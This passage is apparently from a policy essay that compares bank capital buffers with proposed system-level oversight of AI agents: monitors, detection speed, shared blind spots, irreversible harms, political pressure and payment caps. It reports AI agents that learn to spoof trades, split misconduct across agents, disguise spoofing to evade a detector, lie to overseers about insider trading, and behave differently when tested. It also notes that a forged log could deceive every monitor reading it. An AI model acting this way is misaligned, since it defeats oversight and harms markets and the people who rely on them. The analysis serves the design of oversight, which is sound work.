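Rebuilding the buffer may be the hardest decision, since banks are less willing to use released capital if they expect the requirement to return soon. Poland has said it would not normally restore its neutral rate until at least two years after a release. The Netherlands plans to rebuild in annual steps of 1 percentage point. Britain released its buffer in March 2020 and took more than three years to raise it to 2 percent. If a second shock had hit during that time, regulators would have had a much smaller buffer to release, or none.

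### Permanently higher capital as the alternative

Malz (2019) prefers permanently higher capital and simpler banks. Cochrane also wants protection that doesn't depend on officials' reading of the cycle, as do Cecchetti and Schoenholtz. If banks always hold a great deal of capital, the authority doesn't need a neutral rate, and there is no buffer release for ministers to request.

A requirement that never falls has a drawback when banks take losses. Suppose the bank with €400 billion of risk-weighted assets has exactly the capital it needs, loses €4 billion and cannot raise more:

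| Requirement | Capital before the loss | Capital after the loss | Assets the bank can still support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10% | €40 billion | €36 billion | €360 billion |
| 9% plus 1% that the authority releases | €40 billion | €36 billion | €400 billion |
| Fixed at 20% | €80 billion | €76 billion | €380 billion |

The first two banks start with the same capital, but only the first has to shrink. The releasable buffer prevents the selling spiral described at the start, if the authority releases it. The third bank also has to shrink, but only half as much as the first, and it is much further from failure. It gets that protection without any official having to act, but the protection requires another €40 billion of capital in every year.

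The appeal of the third option depends largely on how much capital costs. If the cost per point stayed the same over such a large increase, another 10 points would lower GDP by 1 to 2 percent, which is hard to justify unless crises are both frequent and very costly. If capital costs much less than that, there is little reason to rely on officials to adjust it.

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz's conservation buffer was meant to keep banks from being forced to shrink, but banks seemed reluctant to use such buffers in 2020, which is evidence against the approach.

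Simpler banks would help under either approach. Authorities set both permanent requirements and neutral rates as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, so a bank holds too little capital if its official risk measure is too low. This error is easier to spot in a bank that takes deposits and makes ordinary loans than in one with thousands of complicated contracts.

A country can also combine fixed requirements with releasable buffers. In the 2025 version of their paper, Muñoz and Smets justify using both because banks can fail and because limits on borrowing can make a downturn worse. Using another model, Aguilar, Hurtado and colleagues found that the best combination of capital tools raised welfare by more than the sum of the gains from each tool alone. They also estimated that with the best permanent level of capital already in place, credit would have been 5 percent higher and GDP 0.8 percent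 higher during the 2011–13 crisis. A country that doubts its officials will release a buffer in time has reason to make more of the capital permanent.

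## Whether overseers of AI agents would know enough, soon enough

A banking authority that can't tell where the credit cycle stands can still require banks to hold more capital. Researchers have begun to propose similar authorities for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending payments or changing code. An overseer of agents would face the same doubts about what it can know and how fast it can act, and it may have no equivalent of capital requirements.

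A company that tests and monitors its own agents is doing something close to microprudential regulation. A system-level overseer would watch, and could restrain, a population of interacting agents run by many owners.

### Proposals for a system-level overseer

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to trade and negotiate with one another too fast for people to follow. They propose three tiers of oversight. AI overseers would watch transactions as they happen, enforce simple rules, and flag apparent fraud, manipulation or risks to the whole system. Automated adjudicators would take the flagged cases and could suspend an account or transaction while they gathered evidence. Human experts would see only the most complex, unfamiliar or serious cases. All three tiers would rely on tamper-proof records of what every agent did.

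One event they want to prevent is a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in American share prices that many people blame on trading algorithms reacting to one another.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a design closer to existing financial regulation. Firms would run monitors beside each AI model and across the whole company, and independent auditors would check them. Regulators would run their own monitoring agents, which would pool anonymised data from many firms, add public market data, and look for collusion, growing concentration or coordinated attacks that no single firm could see. Regulators could also order every firm to change its controls.

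Kurshan and colleagues use the example of spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price without intending to fill them. In earlier simulations, a trading agent that had only been told to make a profit learned to spoof. Several agents could also divide the spoofing among themselves so that none looks suspicious alone. A monitor covering all of a firm's orders might catch this, and a regulator's monitor might catch it across firms. Kurshan and colleagues describe where each detector would go but did not build the combined system. Both proposals are designs, and their performance is unknown.

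### Why agents need watching as a group

The case for monitoring AI agents as a group resembles the case of the selling spiral among banks. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, point out that in a crisis banks often do best by copying each other. The first bank to sell gets the best price, and the last may fail. They expect AI to strengthen this pattern because few firms can afford to develop leading models, so most will buy from a handful of suppliers and end up with a similar view of risk.

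If AI systems all predict that a shock will pass, they hold or buy and the shock fades quickly, but if they all sell, a crisis that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the same worry about agents reacting alike.

Testing agents one at a time can miss this kind of behaviour, because it doesn't show how they react to one another. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who both work in the Federal Reserve System, study the problem mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They model a population of agents that share a foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which developers build particular agents. They chose all their numbers to show how their mathematical models behave, and did not estimate them from real agents.

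In one version, an agent does more harm when its peers do. If λ is the weight it puts on their average behaviour, the average harm in a large population is multiplied by

1 / (1 − λ)

At a weight of 0.6, harm is 2.5 times what it would be if the agents ignored one another. Running different foundation models doesn't remove this effect. If the weight rose from 0.1 in normal conditions to 0.6 under stress, average harm would more than double. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this increase. The rise in the weight is an assumption.

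### Recognising danger without knowing the right price

Sceptics of macroprudential policy say an authority can't tell a dangerous boom from a harmless one, partly because nobody can observe an asset's fundamental value. Having AI agents trade shares or houses does not make a bubble easier to recognise.

The knowledge critique matters much less for other work. An overseer can check records to see whether an agent deleted a company's database or paid the wrong supplier, and the answer doesn't depend on profits ten years from now. An overseer can also count some signs of fragility, such as how many agents run on one model or hold passwords to the same systems. Nagaraj and Lee want a register of agents to include these shared dependencies, because two agents on different models are safer together than two otherwise identical agents on the same one.

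A safe level of dependence is harder to determine. In one model of contagion, trouble can spread widely once each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. Suppose shared passwords and software give an average of 0.8, which looks safe. But agents can also persuade one another to take harmful actions. If persuasion adds 0.4, the average rises to 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches 31 percent of the population. If it adds 0.8, the outbreak reaches 64 percent.

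An overseer who had mapped only the technical connections would have called all three populations safe. (The model simply adds the two routes together, which may overstate the danger when the same pairs of agents share software and talk to each other.)

### Records that many companies hold

Hayek argued that the relevant knowledge is scattered and partly unspoken. A loan officer's hunch about a builder never reaches a regulator, whereas a company can log every message an AI agent sends and every payment it makes. The log won't always show why the agent acted, but it is far more complete than any record a bank supervisor gets of a loan officer's day.

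The records are still scattered among many owners. Tomašev and colleagues themselves say that perhaps no single party will be able to see the state of the whole system. Finance had this problem before 2008. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, authorities had not collected some of the data they needed and could not legally combine much of what existed.

One proposed partial remedy is federated learning. Each authority trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The authorities can then build a common model without handing over confidential records. Banks and authorities already use the technique against fraud and money laundering, where they have plenty of past cases to learn from.

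Protecting users' privacy could make oversight harder. Tomašev and colleagues recommend cryptography that lets an agent prove it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget, and that makes it hard to link the agent's transactions over time. This protects people from being tracked or overcharged. But an overseer looking for a gradual build-up of risk needs to link those transactions, so the designers would have to decide who can bypass the protection, and when.

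### Agents and attackers that adapt

The claim that warning signs stop working when people respond to them probably applies more strongly to AI agents than to banks. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the main danger to a deployed agent is an attacker who studies the defences and adapts when those defences change. An AI system may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. The Lucas critique also applies, since owners will redesign their agents once they know the overseer's rules.

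Even a long quiet period can be misleading. Most cyberattacks on finance have been crimes against easier targets, because attacking a system that everyone uses is expensive and invites retaliation. Nagaraj and Lee point out that this record is weak evidence of how a hostile state that doesn't care about either would act. In their model, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort responds to better detection of ordinary harm by putting more of that effort into irreversible acts, which detection cannot stop.

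Overseers can sometimes keep up with agents that learn to evade them. In one simulation that Kurshan and colleagues describe, a model learned to disguise its spoofing as legitimate trading. The researchers then trained a detector against it, and the model eventually had to trade honestly to avoid detection. This result is encouraging, but the researchers knew they were looking for spoofing. An overseer of a whole population of agents would also have to find kinds of misconduct that nobody has named yet.

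### Learning from events that have hardly happened

An overseer would most like to know how often system-wide failures will happen. Nagaraj and Lee admit that "the most important parameter is the least estimable", because a population may have had only one such failure or none.

If agents ran on a large scale for three years without a system-wide failure, that record would rule out very little. The chance of seeing no failures in three years would be 94 percent if the true rate were 2 percent a year, and 41 percent if it were 30 percent a year. Even if failures happened once a year on average, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none.

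Economists tested the credit-to-GDP gap on a few dozen banking crises, and even that was a small sample. Agents also change faster than banks. Nagaraj and Lee would treat any new version of a shared model as a reason to recheck the whole population. Three years of records might cover several generations of models, and the oldest records may be about agents that nobody uses any more.

They advise against presenting a single estimate as if the data supported it. An overseer should instead assume a range of values, including some severe ones, and check which decisions remain sound across it. This is close to Brazier's view that bank regulators should ask how bad a downturn could be rather than try to predict when it will come.

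When something goes wrong, the totals may not show why. If 400 agents at different companies started issuing wrong refunds on the same afternoon, the cause could be a faulty update to a shared model, one compromised agent that infected the others, or agents copying refunds they saw other agents issue. The total number of refunds might look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. The overseer would need to withdraw the update in the first case, cut the connections between agents in the second, and stop agents from seeing one another's decisions in the third.

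According to Nagaraj and Lee, more data of the same kind will not distinguish a common cause from contagion or imitation. Someone has to change who can communicate with whom and see what happens. This is much easier to do with agents than with banks, because nobody can randomly assign banks to watch other banks panic.

Similar experiments could measure how closely agents follow their peers. Researchers have already estimated this for trading agents in a controlled setting, but not how much it increases under stress. Nagaraj and Lee say that if a supervisor could ask for only one number, it should be that increase, because it determines whether agents without a shared model can still fail together.

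They also propose a check for risks that nobody is monitoring. The overseer estimates the population's risk once from the permissions and controls of individual agents, and again from broad indicators such as the share of agents on one model. If the two estimates keep differing, the overseer is probably missing a risk. In their simulation, the indicators explained 95 percent of the variation in risk when they covered every channel, but only 53 percent when one channel was hidden. A real overseer would need incident data to fit the indicators and might have very little.

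### Whether detection can keep up

In banking, an authority could take anywhere from two to five years to recognise a boom and get a buffer into place or slow lending. An overseer of agents could act in seconds, but the harm may also take only seconds. The condition in Nagaraj and Lee is that detection and reaction together must take less time than the harm does. They estimate the average time to detection as

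detection time = time between checks × (½ + ln(1/α) / D)

Here α is the false-alarm level that the overseer accepts, and D measures how much each check reveals. In the example, a trading agent is building a position that will reach its limit in 20 seconds. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, α is 0.001 and D is 0.2. Detecting the problem takes about 3.5 seconds and reacting takes another 0.05 seconds, which leaves plenty of time.

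If the monitor checked every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes. On these numbers, the longest interval that works is a little under 0.6 seconds. Accepting more false alarms by raising α to 0.1 cuts the detection time in the original example from 3.5 seconds to 1.2. But with a check every 30 seconds, detection would still take about six minutes, so no plausible false-alarm level makes up for checking that rarely. Harm can also start and stop before an overseer has gathered enough evidence to detect it.

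People cannot make decisions at this speed, so Tomašev and colleagues propose bringing in human experts last. Most of the early response has to come from automatic holds. A mistaken hold on one payment does little damage if someone lifts it soon. Freezing thousands of agents at once could be much worse, because the companies that depend on them might stop paying suppliers or filling orders. The overseer would then cause the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent, much as a bank authority can deepen a credit crunch by tightening too late.

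### Monitors that share a blind spot

Adding monitors helps less than one might expect when they make the same mistakes. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two monitors, the variance of the average error of N monitors, as a share of one monitor's variance, is

r + (1 − r) / N

| Number of monitors | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Partly shared errors (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
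| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% |

Five monitors do almost as well as a hundred when half of the error is common to all of them. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that read the same activity log, so that anyone who forges the log deceives all five. AI overseers built on the same foundation model would have a similar weakness.

Sometimes the monitors don't collect the relevant information. Suppose they count how many files a coding agent deletes but don't record which ones. If the agent switched from deleting scratch files to deleting the company's main code at the same rate, the count would stay the same, and adding more counters wouldn't reveal the change. Someone has to realise that it matters which files are deleted and build a monitor that records them. This brings back part of the knowledge problem, since an overseer can only look for differences that somebody has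 thought of.

Overseers of AI agents have a way around one difficulty that bank regulators face. When a regulator acts on a warning and no crisis follows, it can't easily tell whether its action worked or the warning was false. Nagaraj and Lee suggest monitoring what an agent attempts as well as what it achieves. If a control blocks every oversized order, the agent's positions look normal, but the attempted orders show that something is wrong. Bank regulators have no comparable record of the risky loans that banks would have made under looser rules.

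### Harm that nobody can undo

The most pessimistic result in Nagaraj and Lee concerns irreversible events, such as a leak of confidential data. If these happen at a constant rate, called the hazard, the chance of at least one over a given time is

1 − exp(−hazard × time)

At a hazard of 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one such event over five years is 9.5 percent. Adding monitors or making them faster doesn't change this figure, because the formula includes neither their number nor their speed. Halving the hazard to 1 percent a year lowers the chance to 4.9 percent. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against such events, by which they mean making the dangerous action unavailable to the agents before they run.

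The result depends on the assumption that the harmful act takes no time and that review cannot intercept it. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the main disagreement is about which acts fit it. An agent's transfer fits if it is final the moment it is sent, but not if it waits an hour for approval, because a reviewer can then stop it.

Nagaraj and Lee accept that oversight can lower the hazard if there is a gap between starting an act and making it final, and that it helps more as the gap grows longer than the time needed to detect and react. They classify the approval step as prevention because it changes what the agent can do alone. Calling it review would be just as reasonable, and would make their claim that only prevention works much less striking.

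If approval before execution stops 80 percent of the harmful acts in the example, the hazard falls to 0.4 percent a year and the five-year risk to 2 percent. Approval gives the reviewer time to stop a harmful act, but the reviewer still has to recognise it among thousands of ordinary requests. If the reviewer catches only 10 percent of the harmful acts, the five-year risk is still 8.6 percent.

Monitoring can also lower the hazard indirectly. If the logs show that agents have nearly leaked a customer database several times, the owner can take away their access. The formula leaves out this effect because the hazard in it is constant for the whole period.

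### Why there is no counterpart to bank capital

A standing buffer lets a bank authority prepare for shocks it can't foresee. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent, because their harms differ from bank losses in three ways:

- Bank losses are all in money. An agent might leak records, pay the wrong person and break a rule in one session, and these harms have no common unit.
- A euro of capital covers a euro of loss wherever it comes from. Safeguards for agents are not interchangeable. Extra reviewers cannot restore a deleted database, and a backup cannot make a leaked file secret again.
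- Money can make good a financial loss later. No reserve can undo a leak.

This argument is convincing for leaked data and destroyed records, but less so for payments, even final ones, because the owner could compensate the victim out of insurance or a deposit. Courts also award money for many harms that have no natural unit of measurement.

Releasing a buffer helps banks keep lending, but compensation alone would not keep services running. The nearest equivalent for agents might be spare capacity, such as staff or simpler software that can take over when an overseer suspends the agents. A company could keep this capacity ready without predicting what will go wrong. It would limit the disruption but not reverse the original harm.

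### What AI adds to supervision

Overseers could use AI themselves, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect it to help a good deal with supervising individual firms. An authority's AI could query a bank's AI directly, check whether it complies with the rules, and compare it with a common standard. Supervisors now rely on reports, periodic inspections and meetings, which are much slower. Supervision also produces many similar cases, so the authority's AI can learn from its mistakes.

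Danielsson and Uthemann are much less hopeful about preventing crises. Authorities respond to each crisis by repairing the weakness that caused it, so the next one tends to start somewhere they are not watching. The data that would reveal it often don't exist until it is too late. Nobody knows in advance how future ministers, bank bosses and central bankers will behave under severe stress. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI has no built-in advantage over human macroprudential supervisors and is least reliable for the most important decisions.

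AI could make markets look safer than they are. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI trading systems to smooth out small shocks and amplify large ones. An authority watching ordinary market movements would see a calmer market and might conclude that AI had made it safer. Crockett noticed the same problem in banking booms.

The most promising proposal is to use links between AI systems for testing. An authority could describe a sudden fall in bond prices to many firms' systems, ask how each would respond, work out how those responses would affect prices, and ask again. It might find the point at which most of the systems start selling, and could then try different interventions in the simulation before it needed one.

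This would be better than asking bank managers what they would do, but only if the answers are truthful. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which researchers told a language model to obey securities law and maximise profit. The model traded on inside information and then lied to its overseers about it. Running copies of the firms' systems in a simulated market would be safer than relying on what the systems report, although a system that recognises the simulation might behave differently there.

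If private AI systems predict that a central bank will be unprepared for a fast crisis, they may sell early and help cause one. A test that leaves out the central bank's reaction could therefore give the wrong answer.

### What is easier and harder than in finance

Some of these differences come from the proposals and studies above, while others are inferences from how agents work:

| Feature | Compared with finance | Basis |
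|---|---|---|
| Logs of actions | Easier, if owners share them | Tomašev and colleagues propose the logs; the comparison is inferred |
| Rerunning an incident | Easier, because investigators can restart the same agents and change one thing | Inferred |
| Experiments and simulation | Easier | Nagaraj and Lee expect experiments to supply some missing numbers; Danielsson and Uthemann propose simulations; the comparison is inferred |
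| Speed of intervention | Easier, with holds in seconds instead of a year's notice | Tomašev and colleagues propose the holds; the comparison is inferred |
| Speed of harm | Harder | Danielsson and Uthemann |
| Length of the record | Harder, with perhaps no system-wide event to study | Nagaraj and Lee; the comparison is inferred |
| Changes of model | Harder, because old evidence goes out of date | Nagaraj and Lee call for new checks; the loss of old evidence is inferred |

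Being able to rerun an incident is probably the most valuable advantage on the list. An investigator with the right records could run the same agents a thousand times with one connection removed and see how often the incident recurred. The results would vary by chance, and the investigator would have to simulate the customers and markets the agents dealt with. That would still be far better evidence than bank regulators usually get after a crisis, when economists argue for decades about what would have happened under a different policy.

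For frequent and reversible harm, such as small mistaken payments, I expect an overseer of agents would know more than a bank supervisor does, because it would see many cases, get quick feedback and be able to test its fixes. The knowledge objection is fairly weak for such harm.

The objection is much stronger for rare failures of the whole system. Logs of ordinary days may not contain the conditions that cause such a failure, and a simulation covers only the situations somebody thought to include. Fast intervention helps only if the overseer recognises the failure in time to stop it. Even a good test goes out of date quickly. If half the agents move to a new model three months later, the overseer has to find out again how the population behaves under stress, possibly before the next release.

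## Political pressure and crude rules in the oversight of AI agents

Suppose an overseer stress-tests the purchasing agents that 200 companies have built on the same model. In the simulation, one large supplier fails, all the agents order from the same rival within seconds, and the rival's ordering system collapses. The overseer could reduce the danger by delaying every large order by ten minutes. But nothing has gone wrong yet, and the agents are making money for the companies.

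In a hypothetical case, the delay costs each company €500 a day, or €36.5 million a year for all of them. A real collapse would cost €1 billion, and the delay lowers its chance from 10 percent a year to 2 percent. The expected saving is €80 million a year, more than twice the cost. The companies can see the cost in their accounts, but in most years no collapse would have happened even without the delay. An overseer who gives the benefit only a quarter of its true weight counts it as €20 million, which is less than the cost, and is tempted to leave the agents alone.

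So inaction bias also affects the oversight of AI agents, but its strength depends on the kind of harm. If a hold stops 300 duplicate payments in a month, the overseer can show the 300 records of blocked attempts to anyone who complains. The overseer would have no such record of a collapse that was prevented.

Limits on AI agents would also draw complaints from different people than mortgage limits do. Mortgage limits stop some voters from getting loans, and authorities seem to hold back on them before elections. A delay on AI purchasing agents annoys companies, and most of their customers will never hear of it. Industry pressure is therefore probably a greater worry than voter pressure for AI agents, especially if a few suppliers provide most of the models.

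System-level overseers have only been proposed so far, so the nearest evidence comes from governments and evaluators that deal with single models and their developers.

### American control over new models in 2026

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, told officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary channel for developers to engage with the government before releasing a model. The order covered "frontier" models, roughly the most capable general-purpose ones, but did not define the term. Developers could give the government access to a model for thirty days before release. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* describes this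 period as time for officials to find and address security threats.

The order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

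The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still did not know in October which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

There is a reasonable case for intervening. If a model can find security holes, attackers can use it the day it comes out, so a government that waits for harm will act too late. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic itself argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, is highly critical but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

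RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, argued that a government that controls a developer's access to revenue can extract concessions, including on speech. Conner imagined officials secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other.

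The law may offer little protection. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argued that courts would stop compulsory preapproval unless a statute authorized it. But after the GPT-5.6 restriction, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that preapproval had in effect arrived. Courts have little to rule on when a company agrees to a request because of what happened to its competitor.

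Axios' *AI+ Government* points out that the administration had come into office promising to keep government out of the industry's way, yet it forced two advanced models off the market before they had caused a disaster. This seems to contradict the prediction that officials will wait, but the administration had unusual reasons to act. The developer had announced the danger itself, so officials would have been easy to blame for ignoring it, and the export controls affected one company for less than three weeks. Neither condition would hold if officials delayed 200 companies for years because of a simulation.

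The case also points to the danger that politics can make an overseer too strict with companies it dislikes. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and Transformer's writer suspected that the administration wanted to hurt the company. The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against this, since OpenAI had recently signed a defence contract. But the government asked OpenAI and compelled Anthropic, which is consistent with either a security decision or a grudge. The government hasn't published its criteria, so outsiders can't tell which it was.

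Britain has relied on cooperation, which leaves more power with the developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex as saying that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier. The refusal shows that a company can opt out of a test it would rather avoid, though it doesn't make the arrangement worthless.

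All these decisions concerned whether a company could release a model. An overseer of a population of agents would make far more decisions, most of them automatic, about agents no official had heard of. The analogy therefore supports only a limited lesson, that anyone who can suspend agents can also favour their owners' competitors. Even a short suspension could benefit a competitor if the agents trade or bid for contracts.

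### An evaluator that needs the company's permission

An overseer also needs information that only the companies have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an outsider can learn with a company's help, and how little of it may reach the public. METR, an evaluation group that relies on donations, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

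According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

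METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main calculation, based on Anthropic's index of test scores, gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore know that METR settled on about two but can't see much of what persuaded it. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Someone worried about a race to build powerful AI might well agree with that. Any company would also want to keep such information from its competitors, so an outsider can't tell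 how much each motive mattered.

The arrangement did protect METR in some ways. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it disagreed with Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

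This is hard to reconcile with simple capture. A subtler worry is that METR can do such work only with a company's permission. It has worked with five large AI companies on risk assessments, and they have given it access and free use of their models. METR has a policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any that remain. Even so, an evaluator that hopes to return has some reason to phrase its findings gently, even if no one asks it to. Nothing suggests that METR did so here, but readers who can't see the evidence have to take that partly on trust.

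METR studied one developer, whereas an overseer of agents would depend on many owners. With the same staffing, studying 200 companies at once would take 500 people. Automatic logs could replace most of those people, but each owner would still have reasons to withhold or redact some records, possibly the ones that connect its agents to another company's.

Owners may also prefer not to collect the records. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm that monitors its agents closely produces the evidence a regulator needs to punish it, while a firm that barely monitors them can plead ignorance. An overseer that punished every fault it found in the logs would therefore get worse logs. It might do better to punish missing records more heavily than honestly reported mistakes.

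They also doubt that regulators have the expertise to combine information from many firms and identify systemic risks. Since most of that expertise probably lies with the staff of the big AI suppliers, they suggest that the law might make the suppliers do the analysis. This would help with the knowledge problem but make capture much easier, because a supplier would be judging whether too many firms depended on its own product. (Microsoft, which sells AI services, helped to fund the research, and Reed and colleagues take responsibility for the views in it.)

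### Rules addressed to one firm at a time

If limits were fixed in advance, companies would have fewer officials to pressure. Agents also often act too fast for anyone to use judgement. Oversight of agents would therefore rely more on fixed rules than the CCyB does, so it matters more whether those rules are too crude.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board proposed twelve "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported that they include limits on what agents may do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount. Firms could also adapt the controls they use for staff and treat agents as "synthetic employees". In a survey that Reuters cited, 52 percent of respondents in the financial sector were using agents, but more than half of those users were only running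 trials.

The practices are not binding. The FSB (2026) said that it did not intend to set an international standard and had not written the practices for the new risks from frontier models, though some would help with those risks. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reported that the final version came out in October and also contains twelve practices. The law firm Linklaters thinks that supervisors may come to use them as a benchmark anyway, so they could gradually become something like a rule.

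The boundaries and approval thresholds are mainly microprudential, because they help each firm control its own agents. Reed and colleagues argue that finance's existing macroprudential tools don't fill the gap, because they focus on human failure rather than failures that emerge when agents interact. For example, agents that share training data and similar models may settle on the same strategy without anyone planning it. Reed and colleagues note that the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs, has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026.

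Their contrast between people and AI agents is too sharp. They write that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional, but in the selling spiral each bank sold assets to meet its own capital requirement, and nobody intended the combined result. Bank capital also absorbs losses whether a person or a machine caused them. Their argument is stronger if it focuses on what the tools control and how quickly. Raising a capital requirement takes months, and it does not stop a well-capitalised bank's agents from paying the wrong people within hours.

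Reed and colleagues also criticise rules that prescribe detailed procedures, such as those in the European Union's AI Act. A regulator can check that a firm carried out a test without knowing whether the test made anything safer. A procedure that suits credit scoring may be pointless for moderating online posts, and a risk that nobody foresaw in 2024 may escape the strictest rules. Reed and colleagues would have firms devise more of their own safeguards and have supervisors monitor the systems in real time, largely through AI, possibly with the power to suspend them. This approach is more flexible, but it brings back the discretion that fixed rules were meant to remove.

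### A payment cap and a hundred agents

Suppose the rules limit each payment by an agent to €10,000. If a hundred agents each send €9,900, they move €990,000 without breaching the limit. Money launderers have long split up cash deposits to stay under reporting thresholds. Agents may do the same without any plan to evade the limit. A hundred companies' agents could each accept the same false invoice, and every payment would look ordinary to the company that made it.

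Requiring human approval for payments above €10,000 fails in the same way, since no payment reaches the threshold. If the limit were lowered to €1,000, moving the same sum would take at least 990 payments, which is little trouble for someone who can copy the software that makes them. The lower limit would also delay many more legitimate payments.

A cap on the whole population would catch the pattern. Suppose all agents together can send no more than €500,000 an hour, and that the other agents normally send 400 payments of €1,000 each in that time. If the hundred agents go first, the cap stops them after 50 payments, when €495,000 has gone:

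| Rule | Money the hundred agents move | Ordinary payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 per payment | €990,000 | 0 of 400 |
| Also €500,000 an hour for all agents | €495,000 | 395 of 400 |

The population-wide cap halves the loss but stops nearly everyone else from paying their bills for the rest of the hour. Someone who only wanted to cause disruption could exploit this by sending 50 payments between accounts they controlled, which would block the other agents while letting the attacker keep the money.

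The cap could also block payments when they are most needed. Ordinary payments rise on paydays, and they might jump in an emergency when many companies have to find a new supplier quickly. Similarly, following the Basel guide tends to mean raising capital requirements in a recession. If agents can see that the total is close to the limit, each has a reason to pay immediately, which makes the total reach the limit sooner.

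An overseer could send the excess payments to human reviewers instead of blocking them. In this example, one reviewer would need about 37 hours to check the 50 suspicious payments and 395 ordinary ones at five minutes each. Software could sort out some of the obvious cases first.

Narrower caps do less damage. If all the false invoices named the same bank account, a limit of €50,000 an hour on what any recipient could receive from agents would stop the payments after five, at €49,500, without affecting anyone else. Someone with a hundred accounts could get round this limit. A cap on each owner's agents would stop them if they also owned all the agents, but not if they had tricked agents belonging to a hundred companies. An overseer would probably want several narrow caps, with a much looser cap on all agents combined as a last resort.

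All of these caps take effect after some money has gone. That may be acceptable if a bank can reverse the payments or an insurer can cover them. Nagaraj and Lee's argument for prevention is stronger for acts that nobody can undo, where the safer rule is to not let an agent complete the act alone.

### Remedies that could transfer

A duty to either act on a recommendation or publicly explain why not would suit decisions that take weeks, such as whether to delay those 200 companies' orders. For emergency holds, the explanation would have to come afterwards, perhaps within a day.

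This would need a law that defines who is responsible. Conner proposes something similar for the American government's power over models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to override a restriction. The arrangement would also need a way to handle secrets, because a full explanation might reveal an unfixed weakness to attackers. METR's agreement with Anthropic suggests a minimum standard: the overseer discloses that it is withholding evidence and whether its decision depended on that evidence.

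Tech Policy Press suggests that the American government could keep its detailed security tests classified but publish a screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. An overseer of AI agents could similarly publish the share of agents running on each model and the level that would trigger a review, while keeping its methods for detecting fraud secret.

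That would require a register that owners had to keep up to date, and a definition of when two versions count as the same model. Otherwise a supplier could sell one model under ten names, making the population of agents look more varied than it was. As with the CCyB, the overseer should have to explain its decisions even when the indicators are low.

Pre-set limits with recorded overrides suit the speed of AI agents best. The overseer would set the limits in a quiet period and software would enforce them, but a named official could lift a limit for a stated time and reason. To set sensible limits, the overseer would need records of past payments and a reliable way to link each agent to its owner. It would also need staff on duty at all hours who could tell a genuine emergency from a trick. Companies would need another way to make urgent payments when a limit stopped their agents.

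Companies that could no longer argue about each payment would push for overrides instead. If officials lifted the cap every Friday because large firms complained, the higher limit would soon become the normal limit for Fridays. A public list of who asked for an override, who got one and why would make such favouritism easier to spot. Each override should also expire automatically, so that the usual limit returns if an official puts off a decision.
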